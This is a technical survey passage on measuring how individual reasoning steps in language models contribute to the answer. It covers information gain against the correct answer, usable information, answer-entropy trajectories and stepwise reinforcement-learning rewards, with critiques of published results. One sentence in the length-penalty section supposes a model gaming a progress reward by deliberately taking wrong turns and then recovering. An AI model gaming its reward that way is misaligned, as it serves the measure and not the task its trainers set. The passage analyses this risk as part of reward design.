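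Ton and colleagues use both versions. They average the gain over all steps of one kind, such as every multiplication, to find out which operations a model is bad at. This requires sorting the steps by kind first. To find the mistake in a particular trace, they flag any step whose individual score falls below a threshold.

### When a zero gain means failure

Ton and colleagues rely on several assumptions to treat a low gain as a sign of error. They describe every problem as a chain of primitive operations, such as additions and multiplications, and assume that a model can perform only operations it can build from those in its training data. When a problem requires an operation the model cannot build, the model does something else. The crucial assumption is that everything it writes from then on adds no information about the correct answer. From this they prove that the average gain is zero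 at the first such operation and at every step after it.

Under the theorem, the gain is zero if an operation is beyond the model, so a positive gain is evidence that the model can perform the operation. A zero gain does not show that the model can't, because a correct step that repeats an earlier one also adds nothing. The theorem's crucial assumption is also very strong. It would hold if a model that failed at addition wrote random numbers, but such models usually write numbers that are nearly right.

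### Experiments with planted and natural errors

In the first experiment, a program rather than a language model wrote the traces by applying five operations in turn to a list of five whole numbers. Ton and colleagues corrupted one operation in each of five versions. In four versions, the error occurred at random half the time. In the other, the third step went wrong exactly when a particular number in the second step's output exceeded 150. The supervisor was GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In all five versions, the gain stayed positive until the faulty step and then turned negative. The outcome reward model and Math-Shepherd also usually found the faulty step, except in the version with the predictable error.

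That version was designed to make the outcome reward model and Math-Shepherd fail. The outcome reward model could predict after the second step that the trace would fail, so its estimate dropped one step too early. Math-Shepherd's completer had the same fault and repeated the error every time, so every continuation of a trace that was going to fail also failed, whichever step it started from. Both methods accurately estimated this model's chance of success but did not locate the faulty step. A completer without the fault would presumably have located it.

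In the second experiment, Llama-3-8B computed 3*x*, then 2*y*, then 3*x* + 2*y*, for whole numbers below 100,000. It got the first right 80% of the time, the second 98% and the third 42%. The average information gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027, so the gain was close to zero at the step where most errors occurred. These averages seem to cover only traces that ended in a wrong answer, since Math-Shepherd's success rate after the last step was 0.07% rather than 42%. The outcome reward model gave 0.24 after every step. Most failures occurred when one number was large and the other small, which the reward model could detect from the question.

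The third experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. GPT-4 wrote the solutions and then rewrote them so that every multiplication was wrong. Ton and colleagues kept wrong solutions only if they contained both a multiplication and a subtraction, and correct solutions only if they contained neither. The outcome reward model therefore learned to associate subtraction with wrong answers, and gave it a 0.013 chance of leading to a correct one. The information gain was 0.026 for multiplication and between 0.99 and 1.06 for the other three operations, including subtraction.

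This result fits the method's purpose better than its theory. In theory, the gain should be zero after a failed step, but subtraction had an average gain of 1.06 even though every subtraction in the data shared a solution with a failed multiplication. In one published example, the model doubles 12 to get 46 and later subtracts to get 62 pages instead of the correct 84. Either most subtractions came before the multiplication, or steps after a failure can still be informative.

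The last experiment is the most realistic because it uses natural errors and human labels from PRM800K. The average gain was 0.168 for steps that people marked positive, 0.058 for negative steps and −0.011 for neutral ones. The outcome reward model's average was about 0.74 for all three. The table shows how well each method detected individual wrong steps. The last two rows have no Math-Shepherd results because it would have failed trivially on the altered GSM8K data, and the model that wrote the PRM800K solutions is not public.

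| Experiment | Accuracy of gain | Outcome reward model | Math-Shepherd | Wrong steps that gain caught | Correct steps that gain flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third step depends on second | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 98% | 6% |
| 3*x*, 2*y*, 3*x* + 2*y* | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 51% | 2% |
| GSM8K, multiplication always wrong | 0.72 | 0.58 | – | 95% | 62% |
| PRM800K | 0.74 | 0.69 | – | 84% | 37% |

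On PRM800K, the gain caught more wrong steps than the outcome reward model (84% against 55%), but it also flagged about twice as many correct ones (37% against 18%). The test set contained equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, which makes both methods look better than they would if wrong steps were rarer. If only one step in ten were wrong, the gain would flag about 42 of every 100 steps, and about 33 of those would be correct steps. The method also needs some step-level labels when used this way, because Ton and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated correct from wrong steps on held-out data.

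The PRM800K averages also call for caution because the supervisor was again GPT-2, which can do very little competition mathematics. Some of the gain for positive steps may come from lines that simply state the answer, which GPT-2 only has to copy. Negative steps have fewer chances to gain this way because labelling usually stopped at the first negative step.

### Why wrong steps gain and needed steps gain unequally

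Wrong steps in PRM800K have an average gain of 0.058, which suggests that they carry some information about the answer, since the average would otherwise be about zero. One of the published Llama-3-8B traces shows how this can happen. With *x* = 51,290 and *y* = 90,718, the model wrote that 3*x* is 153,770, which is 100 too low, and then gave a final answer of 335,206 instead of 335,306. Five of the six digits are right, so seeing the wrong total would make the correct one much easier to guess. A supervisor trained on many such traces can learn which digits are likely to be right.

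Other wrong steps are informative because they are partly right. For example, a step may use the right formula but make an arithmetic error. Even a completely wrong step may indicate whether the answer is a fraction or a large whole number. Whole traces that end in a wrong answer can also add information. In *CIGPO* (2026), which trains models that gather evidence over several turns, total gain averaged 4.06 in runs that ended correctly and 2.10 in runs that ended wrongly. Easier questions may explain part of the difference, according to the paper.

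Neutral steps scored lower than wrong ones, which makes sense if the score measures relevance more than correctness. A failed attempt at the central calculation gives more information about the answer than a true remark about something else. This is a concern when using the score to find mistakes, but not when using it to find padding.

The gain also divides credit unevenly. Computing 3*x* + 2*y* requires both terms, yet 3*x* scored 0.67 and 2*y* scored 0.24. There are at least three possible reasons. The first term varies over a wider range, so it determines more of the total's leading digits. It is also harder to compute, and seeing 2*y* adds little for a supervisor that can already double *y*. Finally, 3*x* always came first. Ton and colleagues did not reverse the order, so their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

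A step's score can depend entirely on the order of the steps. Suppose the question is whether the sum of two long products is even, and the supervisor cannot work out whether either product is odd. Before any steps, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. The step "the first product is odd" leaves the probability at 0.5 and scores zero. The next step, "the second product is odd", raises it to 1 and scores a full bit. If the model had written the steps in the opposite order, their scores would have been swapped. Averaging over all orders, as Shapley values do, would give each step half a bit. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) describes a related problem with changes in success rate, which stay at zero through much of a trace because progress often takes several steps together.

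### Why there is any gain to measure

All of these results, including the measured gain of 0.67, seem to conflict with the equation above. The question gives *x* and *y*, which determine 3*x* + 2*y*, so the answer has no entropy once the question is known. Every term in the equation is therefore zero, and no step can add any mutual information. The same is true of any mathematics problem with a single answer.

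The gain comes from the supervisor's limitations. Its average loss has two parts: the entropy that really remains in the answer, and an error ε, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true answer distribution and the supervisor's. Subtracting the loss after a step from the loss before it gives

$$\text{average measured gain} = I(Y; X_t \mid X_{t-1}) + \varepsilon_{t-1} - \varepsilon_t$$

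When the question fixes the answer, the first term is zero, and the whole measured gain is a reduction in the supervisor's error. The step has done some of the computation that the supervisor could not do for itself. (A step that brings in an outside fact, such as a search result, can add mutual information in the ordinary sense.)

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a theory that fits this situation. Their main example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, it carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. For anyone with limited computing power, it is useless until someone decrypts it. To capture the difference, they fix a set of predictors 𝒱, such as all the functions that one neural network can learn, and define entropy by the best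 prediction that any member of the set can make:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

The second quantity is usable information. It equals ordinary mutual information if 𝒱 contains every possible function. Otherwise it can violate the data processing inequality, the rule that no calculation on *X* can increase its mutual information with *Y*. Decryption increases usable information, and so does writing "12 + 13 = 25" for a predictor that cannot add. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that reasoning in general creates no information with an unlimited computing budget, but makes hidden information accessible with a finite one.

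*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) introduces the version for single cases. It fine-tunes one model to predict the label with the input and another to predict it without, then takes the difference in the label's log-probability. Like the gain from a single step, this difference can be negative, but its average over the data cannot, because a trained predictor can learn to ignore an unhelpful input. An existing model used without such training has no such guarantee, so even its average gain may be negative.

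The score therefore depends on the predictor as well as on the step. If the sum raises a strong predictor's probability for 50 from 0.98 to 0.99 and a weak predictor's from 0.10 to 0.90, the same sentence scores 0.01 with the first and 2.20 with the second. As with completers, a predictor that is too strong or too weak for the question gives most steps a gain near zero, although a weak one still responds to a line that states the answer. The gain also measures only how much a step helps one particular predictor, so it does not establish that the model that wrote the step depended on it.

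The choice of predictor matters more for some tasks than for others. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared four language models and found that their scores for individual inputs correlated above 0.80 when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the task was to judge grammar, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.65. The study scored whole inputs, not reasoning steps, but its results suggest that anyone ranking steps should try a second predictor.

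Training the supervisor for too long may distort the gains, even if it still looks accurate. In the same experiments, usable information fell sharply in overtrained models while their accuracy barely declined, because they became less sure of the right label long before they chose the wrong one. A score also depends on the dataset, so the same text can have different usable information in two datasets where different answers are common.

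*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of score to reasoning steps earlier, without needing a correct answer. It measured how much usable information each step added about the answer the trace itself gave, and judged the trace by its least informative step. A step that supports a wrong answer therefore also counts as informative. The method was tested on reasoning with planted faults, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the score separates faulty traces perfectly. It reached 0.67 for irrelevant sentences, against 0.54 for the best earlier method, but scored lower than earlier methods for word-for-word repetition (0.66 against 0.83).

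### Reading the probability from an existing model

Training a supervisor takes data and computing power, and Ton and colleagues trained a separate one for each simulated model in their first experiment. Using an existing language model, often the one that wrote the trace, takes less of both. The method cuts the trace after each step, appends the correct answer and reads off the probability the model gives it, without any sampling. A trace of 144 sentences needs 145 readings, but once the model has processed the trace, each reading covers only the answer's tokens. For multiple-choice questions, *Think or Not?* (2025) adds a short prompt that asks for the final answer and reads the probability of the correct option from the next token.

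*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) uses an untrained Qwen2.5-7B as the predictor for traces from other models, to avoid the bias of a model assessing itself. It measures perplexity instead of log-probability. For a correct answer of *N* tokens with probability *P*, the perplexity is *P* to the power −1/*N*, so a perfectly predicted answer has a perplexity of 1. A step's score is the fall in perplexity, and a trace's score is the average over its steps:

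$$\Delta I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mathrm{PPL}_{t-1} - \mathrm{PPL}_t\right) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}_0 - \mathrm{PPL}_T}{T}$$

The intermediate perplexities cancel, so a trace's score depends only on its first and last perplexities and its number of steps. Splitting the same text into twice as many steps would halve the score. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning on worked solutions lowered the average from 0.39 to 0.22 on medical questions and from 0.13 to 0.09 on mathematics. The paper interprets this drop as a loss of reasoning quality, but it also reports that the training added redundant steps, which would lower the average even if the reasoning were just as good.

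Perplexity also gives more weight to steps taken when the answer is still hard to predict. A fall from 100 to 50 counts fifty times as much as a fall from 2 to 1, though each doubles the probability of a typical answer token. Scores were around 9 on one medical benchmark and around 0.15 on another. The gap may reflect how predictable the answers were at the start more than it reflects the reasoning. Log-probability avoids this problem, and there is little reason to prefer perplexity for comparing steps.

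*Knowledge or Reasoning?* scores factual correctness separately from the gain, because a step can make the right answer more predictable while relying on a false claim. GPT-4o checks the facts in each step against medical textbooks. On one benchmark, this factual score correlated with accuracy at 0.90, compared with 0.47 for the gain.

### The gain as a training reward

Since 2025, researchers have used the gain to reward steps while training models with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and learns to favor the higher-reward ones. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) rewards each step for making the correct answer more certain. *A²TGPO* (2026) rewards each turn of a model that uses tools, which requires one extra pass over the answer per turn. *P2S* (2026) scores intermediate steps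 by how much they raise the probability of the rest of a reference solution, and uses the answer only for the last step.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use the gain to shorten traces. They cut each trace into chunks of roughly equal length and found that only 4% of chunks gained more than 0.5. When a correct trace is longer than the typical correct attempt at the same problem, they impose a penalty and charge most of it to the chunks with the smallest gains. They also reward progress, but only beyond the best point so far:

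$$\Delta_k = \max\left(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\right)$$

Here ℓₖ is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer after chunk *k*. Suppose it rises from −2.0 to −1.0, drops to −1.5 after a wrong turn and then recovers to −0.9. The plain gains are 1.0, −0.5 and 0.6, but the rewards are 1.0, 0 and 0.1, because a chunk is rewarded only for raising ℓₖ above its previous high. Without this rule, a model rewarded for every rise but not penalized for falls could get more reward by taking wrong turns and then recovering. However, the rule also gives almost no reward to a step that corrects a serious mistake.

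With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 42.3% to 46.5%, while average output length fell by 56%. This is good evidence that many low-gain chunks were unnecessary, at least after the model had adapted to writing less. It is weaker evidence that the gain ranked the chunks correctly, because the training also rewarded correct answers and penalized overall length.

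A reward can also fail to distinguish helpful steps from harmful ones. Deng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning*, use rollouts to estimate the chance of a correct answer before and after each step, then score the step by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. They want to find steps that move the model towards the correct answer, but the divergence doesn't show whether the chance rose or fell. A harmful step can therefore score as high as a helpful one unless someone also checks the direction of the change.

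The choice between probability and log-probability matters most for long answers. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared them as rewards for a whole reasoning trace in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. The probability of the correct answer equals the expected success rate if the model answers at that point, so a change in probability is closely related to a change in step value. But for a long proof, the chance of matching the reference word for word is practically zero, and models trained on the probability learned nothing. Models trained on the log-probability learned, but they almost stopped reasoning. On proofs, the average trace of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model shrank from 474 tokens to 9.

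Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, longer traces were associated with a lower log-probability of the reference answer, which would explain the initial push towards short ones. They had no complete explanation for why the reasoning never returned. It did return on mathematics problems with short answers, where accuracy matched or exceeded that of ordinary training when the model always chose its most probable token. A reference proof is only one of many acceptable proofs, so a step may help prove the theorem without making that particular wording more likely. The gain is therefore easiest to interpret when the correct answer is short and can be written in essentially one way.

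## Measuring the model's uncertainty about its answer during reasoning

Without the correct answer, a researcher can still ask whether a step made the model more certain of *some* answer. The usual method is to estimate the answer distribution just before the step and just after it, and to score the step by the fall in answer entropy:

$$\delta_t = H(A \mid h_{t-1}) - H(A \mid h_t)$$

Here *A* is the model's answer. A simpler version scores a step by how much it raises the model's confidence, which is the probability of either the most likely answer or the answer the model eventually gives. In the earlier problem z = 2(u + v), suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answers 50, 52 and 48 before it writes the sum, and 0.9, 0.1 and 0 afterwards. Entropy falls from 1.30 bits to 0.47, so the sum scores 0.83 bits. Confidence in 50 rises by 0.3, so the sum scores 0.3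 in the simpler version.

Neither score depends on 50 being right. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, point out that the fall in entropy and the true-answer gain can have opposite signs, so falling entropy does not by itself show progress.

### Four ways to obtain the answer distribution

The first is forced answering, in which the researcher cuts the trace after a step, appends a phrase such as "Final answer:", and samples a short answer. Repeating this 100 times and counting the answers estimates the distribution of the model's answers at that step. Each sample takes only a few tokens, but the model has to answer at a point where it would normally have kept writing. Since 2023, researchers have also used forced answering to test whether the later steps of a trace change the answer.

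The second method is to sample the same rollouts used to estimate a step's value, but count how often each final answer appears instead of only the correct one. This takes far more compute than forced answering.

Some methods fall between the two. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, samples five continuations of up to 150 tokens after each step, with no answer phrase. Zhao's traces on grade-school problems averaged 235 tokens, so a continuation from a late step could usually finish, while one from an early step often could not. The method takes the number at the end of each continuation as its answer, so a continuation that stops mid-calculation may contribute an intermediate result.

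If the question has a fixed list of options, no sampling is necessary. *STEP*, a method by Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), appends "Final Answer:" after each step and reads the model's scores for the option letters in a single pass. If *z*ⱼ is the score for option *j*, its probability is

$$q(a_j) = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

This works only if each option begins with a different token. It also ignores the probability of anything else the model might have written. Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives A a probability of 3%, B 1%, and other words 96%. The formula turns this into 75% for A and 25% for B, which looks like a moderately firm preference.

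The last approach gives the prefix to a second, usually smaller model, which assigns probabilities to candidate answers. *UPAIR*, by Yan, Fan and colleagues (2026), does this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on traces from models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. As with the true-answer gain, the probabilities reflect the second model's uncertainty, which may differ from that of the model that wrote the prefix.

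UPAIR also divides the entropy by the number of candidates. Four equally likely candidates then score 2/4 = 0.5, and eight score 3/8 = 0.375. If the candidate list grows during a trace, the score can fall even though uncertainty has risen.

### Forced answers and rollouts can disagree

Forced answering measures what the model would answer if it stopped reasoning now, while rollouts measure which answers it reaches if it continues. The table uses invented figures for the same problem to show how much the two can differ. The model has written "Add first, then double" and is about to write the sum. Assume that it writes 25 nine times in ten and 26 otherwise, and that it later catches the mistake half the time when it writes 26.

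| Text so far | Forced answers | Entropy | Rollout answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 50 (40%), 25 (30%), 52 (20%), 48 (10%) | 1.85 bits | 50 (95%), 52 (5%) | 0.29 bits |
| Plan and "12 + 13 = 25" | 50 (95%), 52 (5%) | 0.29 bits | 50 (100%) | 0 bits |
| Plan and "12 + 13 = 26" | 52 (95%), 50 (5%) | 0.29 bits | 50 (50%), 52 (50%) | 1 bit |

With forced answers, the correct sum and the false sum each score 1.56 bits, because the model can hardly answer without a sum and answers confidently with one. With rollouts, the correct sum scores only 0.29 bits, because the model was very likely to reach it anyway, and the false sum scores −0.71 bits, because it makes the outcome uncertain. Forced answers are more useful for finding which text the model relies on to produce an answer, while rollouts are more useful for finding when the outcome was decided.

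When the model writes its own next step, rollout entropy falls or stays level on average over the steps it might write. This is because the answer distribution before the step is an average of the distributions after each possible step, and the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. In the table, rollout entropy goes from 0.29 bits to an average of 0.1. Forced-answer entropy can rise on average, for instance when the model has started a calculation but not yet reached a result.

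### Choices that change the number

The measured entropy depends on which answers are counted as the same. If three of five samples say "0.5" and two say "1/2", the entropy is 0.97 bits when a program compares them as text and zero when it recognizes them as equal. Merging different answers makes the entropy too low. For example, a rule that keeps only the last number would read both 1/2 and 3/2 as 2. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, repeated Zhao's study and removed currency symbols, thousands separators and a final ".0" from grade-school answers. For competition problems, Cochran compared the model's boxed final expressions, while Zhao describes a rule that looks only for whole numbers and decimals. The same model scored 50.5% on those problems in Cochran's study and 39.4% in Zhao's. Cochran thinks the different rules may be part of the reason.

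Uncertainty is harder to measure for open-ended questions because two responses can give the same answer in different words. One approach, semantic entropy, groups sampled responses by meaning before computing the entropy, so the result depends on the grouping method.

*Unparsable answers.* Zhao discards any continuation without a number and skips a step if fewer than two continuations remain. If only two of five remain and they agree, the entropy is zero, the same as if all five had agreed, even though three failures don't suggest certainty. Zhao never had to skip a step, but Cochran excluded 14% of the grade-school problems for one model, Mistral 7B, because they had fewer than two usable steps. Most of these exclusions resulted from how Cochran split the traces.

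Missing answers can also affect complete traces differently from incomplete ones. When a trace has already stated its answer, the model may have nothing more to write, so the last step yields no samples and the entropy is taken from the previous step instead. In a sample of 100 traces, Cochran found that this happened in 65 of the 67 complete traces and in none of the 33 that had hit the length limit. The "final" entropy was therefore usually measured one step earlier in complete traces than in incomplete ones.

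Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens. For two single-token answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.988 and 0.012. The entropy drops from 0.47 bits to 0.10, even though the model is no more certain. Scores are comparable only at the same temperature, and no temperature gives the "true" uncertainty.

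Entropy estimated from a handful of samples is too low on average, because the samples often miss rare answers. If the model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, five samples all agree 59% of the time, which gives an entropy of zero. The average estimate is 0.32 bits, while the true value is 0.47. For an even split between two answers, the average estimate is 0.83 bits, while the true value is 1. The errors nearly cancel when a reasoning step moves the model from the even split to the 0.9 to 0.1 split. The average measured fall is then 0.52 bits, and the true fall is 0.53.

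The errors in the entropy estimates before and after a step don't cancel when many answers are possible. A step that narrows twenty equally likely answers to five reduces the entropy by 2 bits, but with five samples the average measured fall is only about 0.5 bits. Five samples can show at most five different answers, so they miss most of the uncertainty before the step.

The Miller–Madow correction adds (*K* − 1)/(2*m*) to the entropy estimate, where *K* is the number of different answers seen and *m* is the number of samples. The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The correction is zero when all the samples agree, even though the samples may have missed a rare answer.

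The number of samples also affects how often entropy appears to rise. Zhao calls a trace monotone if its entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. With three samples per step, 84% of traces were monotone, compared with 74% with five and 70% with ten, though the ten-sample figure covers fewer problems. Zhao also found that any tolerance up to 0.10 nats gave identical results. Cochran notes that this is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because five answers can split in only seven ways and the two closest entropies differ by 0.105 nats.

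### What answer uncertainty predicts

Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, compared uncertainty in traces that ended correctly and incorrectly. Two models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, wrote solutions to nearly 5,000 competition problems, and a third, Qwen3-8B, read each solution step by step. After each step, Guo gave the reader the tokens of the known correct answer one at a time, recorded the entropy of its next-token prediction at each position, and averaged the results:

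$$H(Y \mid C) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Y|} H_i$$

Guo's measure requires the correct answer, and it differs from the entropy of the answer distribution. Suppose the correct answer is 50, written as two tokens, and the reader assigns probability 1 to 52. It predicts the 5 and then the 2 with probability 1, so Guo's measure is zero, the same as if it had assigned probability 1 to 50. If it assigns probability 1 to 72 instead, the measurement at the second token reflects what it would predict after a 5, which it had ruled out as the first digit.

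On average, entropy fell faster and further in correct traces than in incorrect ones. In the subjects where the model was least accurate, the average entropy of incorrect traces stayed flat or rose. In easier subjects, it sometimes fell but stayed above that of correct traces. Guo suggests discarding traces whose entropy does not fall. The evidence is averaged over many traces, stretched or compressed to a common number of steps, so it does not show how often this rule would discard a correct trace.

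Guo also plotted the reader's log-probability for the correct answer and found no consistent difference between correct and incorrect traces, though it was often higher for incorrect ones. This casts some doubt on methods that use an untrained model to measure the true-answer gain. However, Guo describes placing the answer directly after the last step, with no phrase to introduce it, so the log-probability may partly depend on whether the reader predicts that any answer comes next.

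A trajectory score combines the readings from one trace into a single number used to predict whether the answer is right. With Qwen2.5-7B, Zhao found that monotone traces were correct 93.2% of the time on grade-school problems, against 81.7% for other traces, and 63.7% against 30.4% on competition problems. Cochran found similar gaps of 9.6 and 27.5 percentage points with the same model. The test worked poorly for a model trained to write long reasoning traces, because only 17 of its 1,319 grade-school traces were monotone. Entropy has more chances to rise in a long trace, and many of that model's traces also hit the length limit.

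Cochran also found that the entropy after the last step ranked traces better than the monotone test did in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. Part of this advantage came from using the same five samples to get both the final entropy and the answer that Cochran marked. When Cochran marked the trace's own answer instead, in a smaller set of competition problems, the AUROC of the final entropy fell from 0.77 to 0.70. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The monotone test scored 0.54 on the same set of problems.

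STEP records the probability of the model's own final answer after each reasoning step and takes an average that gives later steps more weight. Yu and colleagues tested it with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on four multiple-choice benchmarks and obtained AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.92. Measures based on the probabilities of the generated text, such as perplexity, scored between 0.48 and 0.59.

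Giving later steps more weight improved the AUROC by less than 0.01 over a plain average, while giving early steps more weight lowered it. With the 8-billion-parameter model, performance leveled off once the weighting parameter reached about 5 to 10. At 10, the last step of a five-step trace carries 86% of the weight, so the score mostly measures the model's confidence at the end, when the trace has often almost stated its answer.

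### Using uncertainty to stop or redirect a model

If a model becomes certain early, further reasoning may be wasted. *Think Just Enough* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) uses entropy to decide when to stop. The model makes a first attempt of up to 8,192 tokens, and the method averages the entropy of its next-token predictions over the whole attempt, rather than tracking the answer distribution until it settles. If the average is below a threshold, the model stops. Otherwise it gets three more rounds to refine its answer. The threshold is the average entropy of correct first attempts, so setting it requires some questions with known answers.

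They tested three models on two sets of 30 competition problems and one set of 198 science questions. In the main results, stopping early did not reduce accuracy, and the reported token savings ranged from 27% to 51%. Those savings may be overstated, because every figure on the 30-question sets is a whole number of thirtieths (36.7%, for example, is 11 out of 30). This suggests that the figures measure the share of questions that stopped early rather than the share of tokens saved. If the four rounds are equally long, stopping after the first saves three quarters of a question's tokens, and the token savings would be about 20% to 38%.

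Sharma and Chopra found no threshold that worked for every model and benchmark. In Llama 3.3 70B, correct and incorrect attempts had nearly the same average entropy, 0.242 and 0.255 bits. Their measure also mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about wording. It covers a whole attempt, so it doesn't score individual steps.

During reasoning, UPAIR flags a trace as stagnant when the small reader's uncertainty stays above its initial level for two steps and the larger model's internal activations have almost stopped changing. Over three models and five benchmarks, it flagged 64.3% of the traces that would have ended wrongly and 5.4% of those that would have ended correctly. In one setting, 73% of the traces flagged by uncertainty alone were wrong, compared with 92% when Yan and colleagues also required the activations to have stalled.

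These figures are hard to reconcile with the same paper's test of different reader sizes. In that test, the same 1.5-billion-parameter reader flagged 82.1% of the wrong traces and 32.9% of the correct ones, with all other settings supposedly unchanged. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Flagging a third of correct traces, rather than a twentieth, would make the flag much less useful.

### Predicting a correct trace does not identify the step responsible

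All of these studies check their scores against one label per trace, which cannot show whether the credit went to the right steps. The step scores in a trace add up to the total fall in entropy, just as changes in step value add up to the overall change in value. Dividing the credit differently among the steps would not change this total, so the total would predict correctness equally well.

The plain average in STEP has the same limitation. Suppose the probability of the model's final answer is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 after three successive steps. The average is 0.67, and the third step gets the most credit because it raises the probability by 0.3. Swapping the last two probabilities would leave the average at 0.67, but the second step would then show a rise of 0.4 and the third a fall of 0.3. Shuffling the probabilities within every trace would therefore make the step scores meaningless without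 changing the AUROC.

A trace can also count as monotone without any step having helped. On an easy question, the model may be certain of the right answer from the start, so its entropy is zero throughout and every step scores zero. Zhao found that monotone traces were more often correct even after allowing for how often three independent attempts at the question agreed, so difficulty is probably not the whole explanation. But this finding compares whole traces and doesn't show which steps helped.

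UPAIR comes closest to testing a particular point in a trace, because it intervenes there. When it detects stagnation, it adjusts the probabilities of words that signal reflection to push the model towards a different approach. On one set of 30 competition problems, this raised the number of correct answers from 15 to 20, while applying the same adjustment throughout every trace lowered it to 12. UPAIR therefore apparently intervened at useful moments, but these results don't establish that the step just before each intervention caused the stagnation, since the model may have begun a failing approach many steps earlier.

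## When falling uncertainty means progress towards the correct answer

A step can make a model more certain of a wrong answer, and the step that corrects the mistake can make the model less certain again. Suppose a question has three possible answers and only the first is correct. The table gives two scores for each step of one trace, the fall in answer entropy and the true-answer gain, both in nats.

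| Point in the trace | Correct answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | Entropy | Fall in entropy | True-answer gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.05 | – | – |
| After step 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| After step 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.94 | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| After step 3 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The entropy score is positive for step 1, which halves the probability of the correct answer, and negative for step 2, which has the largest true-answer gain. The two scores' totals over the whole trace are close, at 0.83 and 0.87, so comparing totals would not reveal the problem.

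### The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues propose a condition under which falling entropy does indicate progress. They call it the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption: among steps that lower answer entropy, the average true-answer gain is positive. If δₜ is the fall in entropy at step *t* and *g*ₜ is the true-answer gain, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[g_t \mid \delta_t > 0] \ge \varepsilon_t > 0$$

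The average covers many questions and the model's traces for them, and the assumption must hold at every position where entropy sometimes falls. If all of a model's traces looked like the one above, the assumption would fail at step 1 and hold at step 3. It doesn't apply to steps that leave entropy unchanged or raise it, such as step 2, so an entropy score can penalize a useful correction even when the assumption holds.

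Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove with a small example that falling entropy does not guarantee that the assumption holds. A model starts by giving two answers equal probability, and its first step is equally likely to be either of two words. One word raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9, and the other lowers it to 0.1. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats in both cases, but the gains in the correct answer's log-probability are 0.59 and −1.61, which average −0.51.

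The average gain over all the steps that a model might write next cannot be positive, with these numbers or any others, however good the model is. This is because the rollout probability is already an average over those steps, and a logarithm falls more when a probability decreases than it rises when the probability increases by the same amount. The assumption can therefore hold only if the steps that do not lower entropy have a negative average gain.

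A capable model can meet that requirement. In the earlier rollout example, the correct sum raised the probability of the right answer from 95% to 100% and lowered entropy, while the false sum reduced that probability to 50% and raised entropy. The gains were 0.05 and −0.64, so the step that lowered entropy also helped. This limit on the average gain does not apply to forced answers or separate predictors, because their predictions before a step need not equal the average of their predictions after it.

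With only two possible answers, entropy depends only on how far the probability of the correct answer is from one half. The two scores therefore agree while that probability stays above one half, because every fall in entropy is then progress. While it stays below one half, progress raises entropy, and a fall in entropy is a move away from the correct answer. For example, when the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, entropy increases from 0.50 to 0.67 nats. With more answers the relation is looser, but the assumption should still hold most often when the model already favors the correct answer.

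### What training can and cannot transfer

Next-token training makes a model imitate the statistical patterns in its training text. Suppose the early part of a trace in this text carries information about the answer. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that a model which imitates the text closely enough will write traces that carry information about its own answers, and will keep at least half of the original mutual information.

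Their theorem does not involve the correct answer. If the training text contained many solutions that stated 12 + 13 = 26 and then gave 52, a model could learn that 26 predicts 52. Writing 26 would then lower its answer entropy and lead it to the wrong answer. General pretraining text contains many mistakes, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting them.

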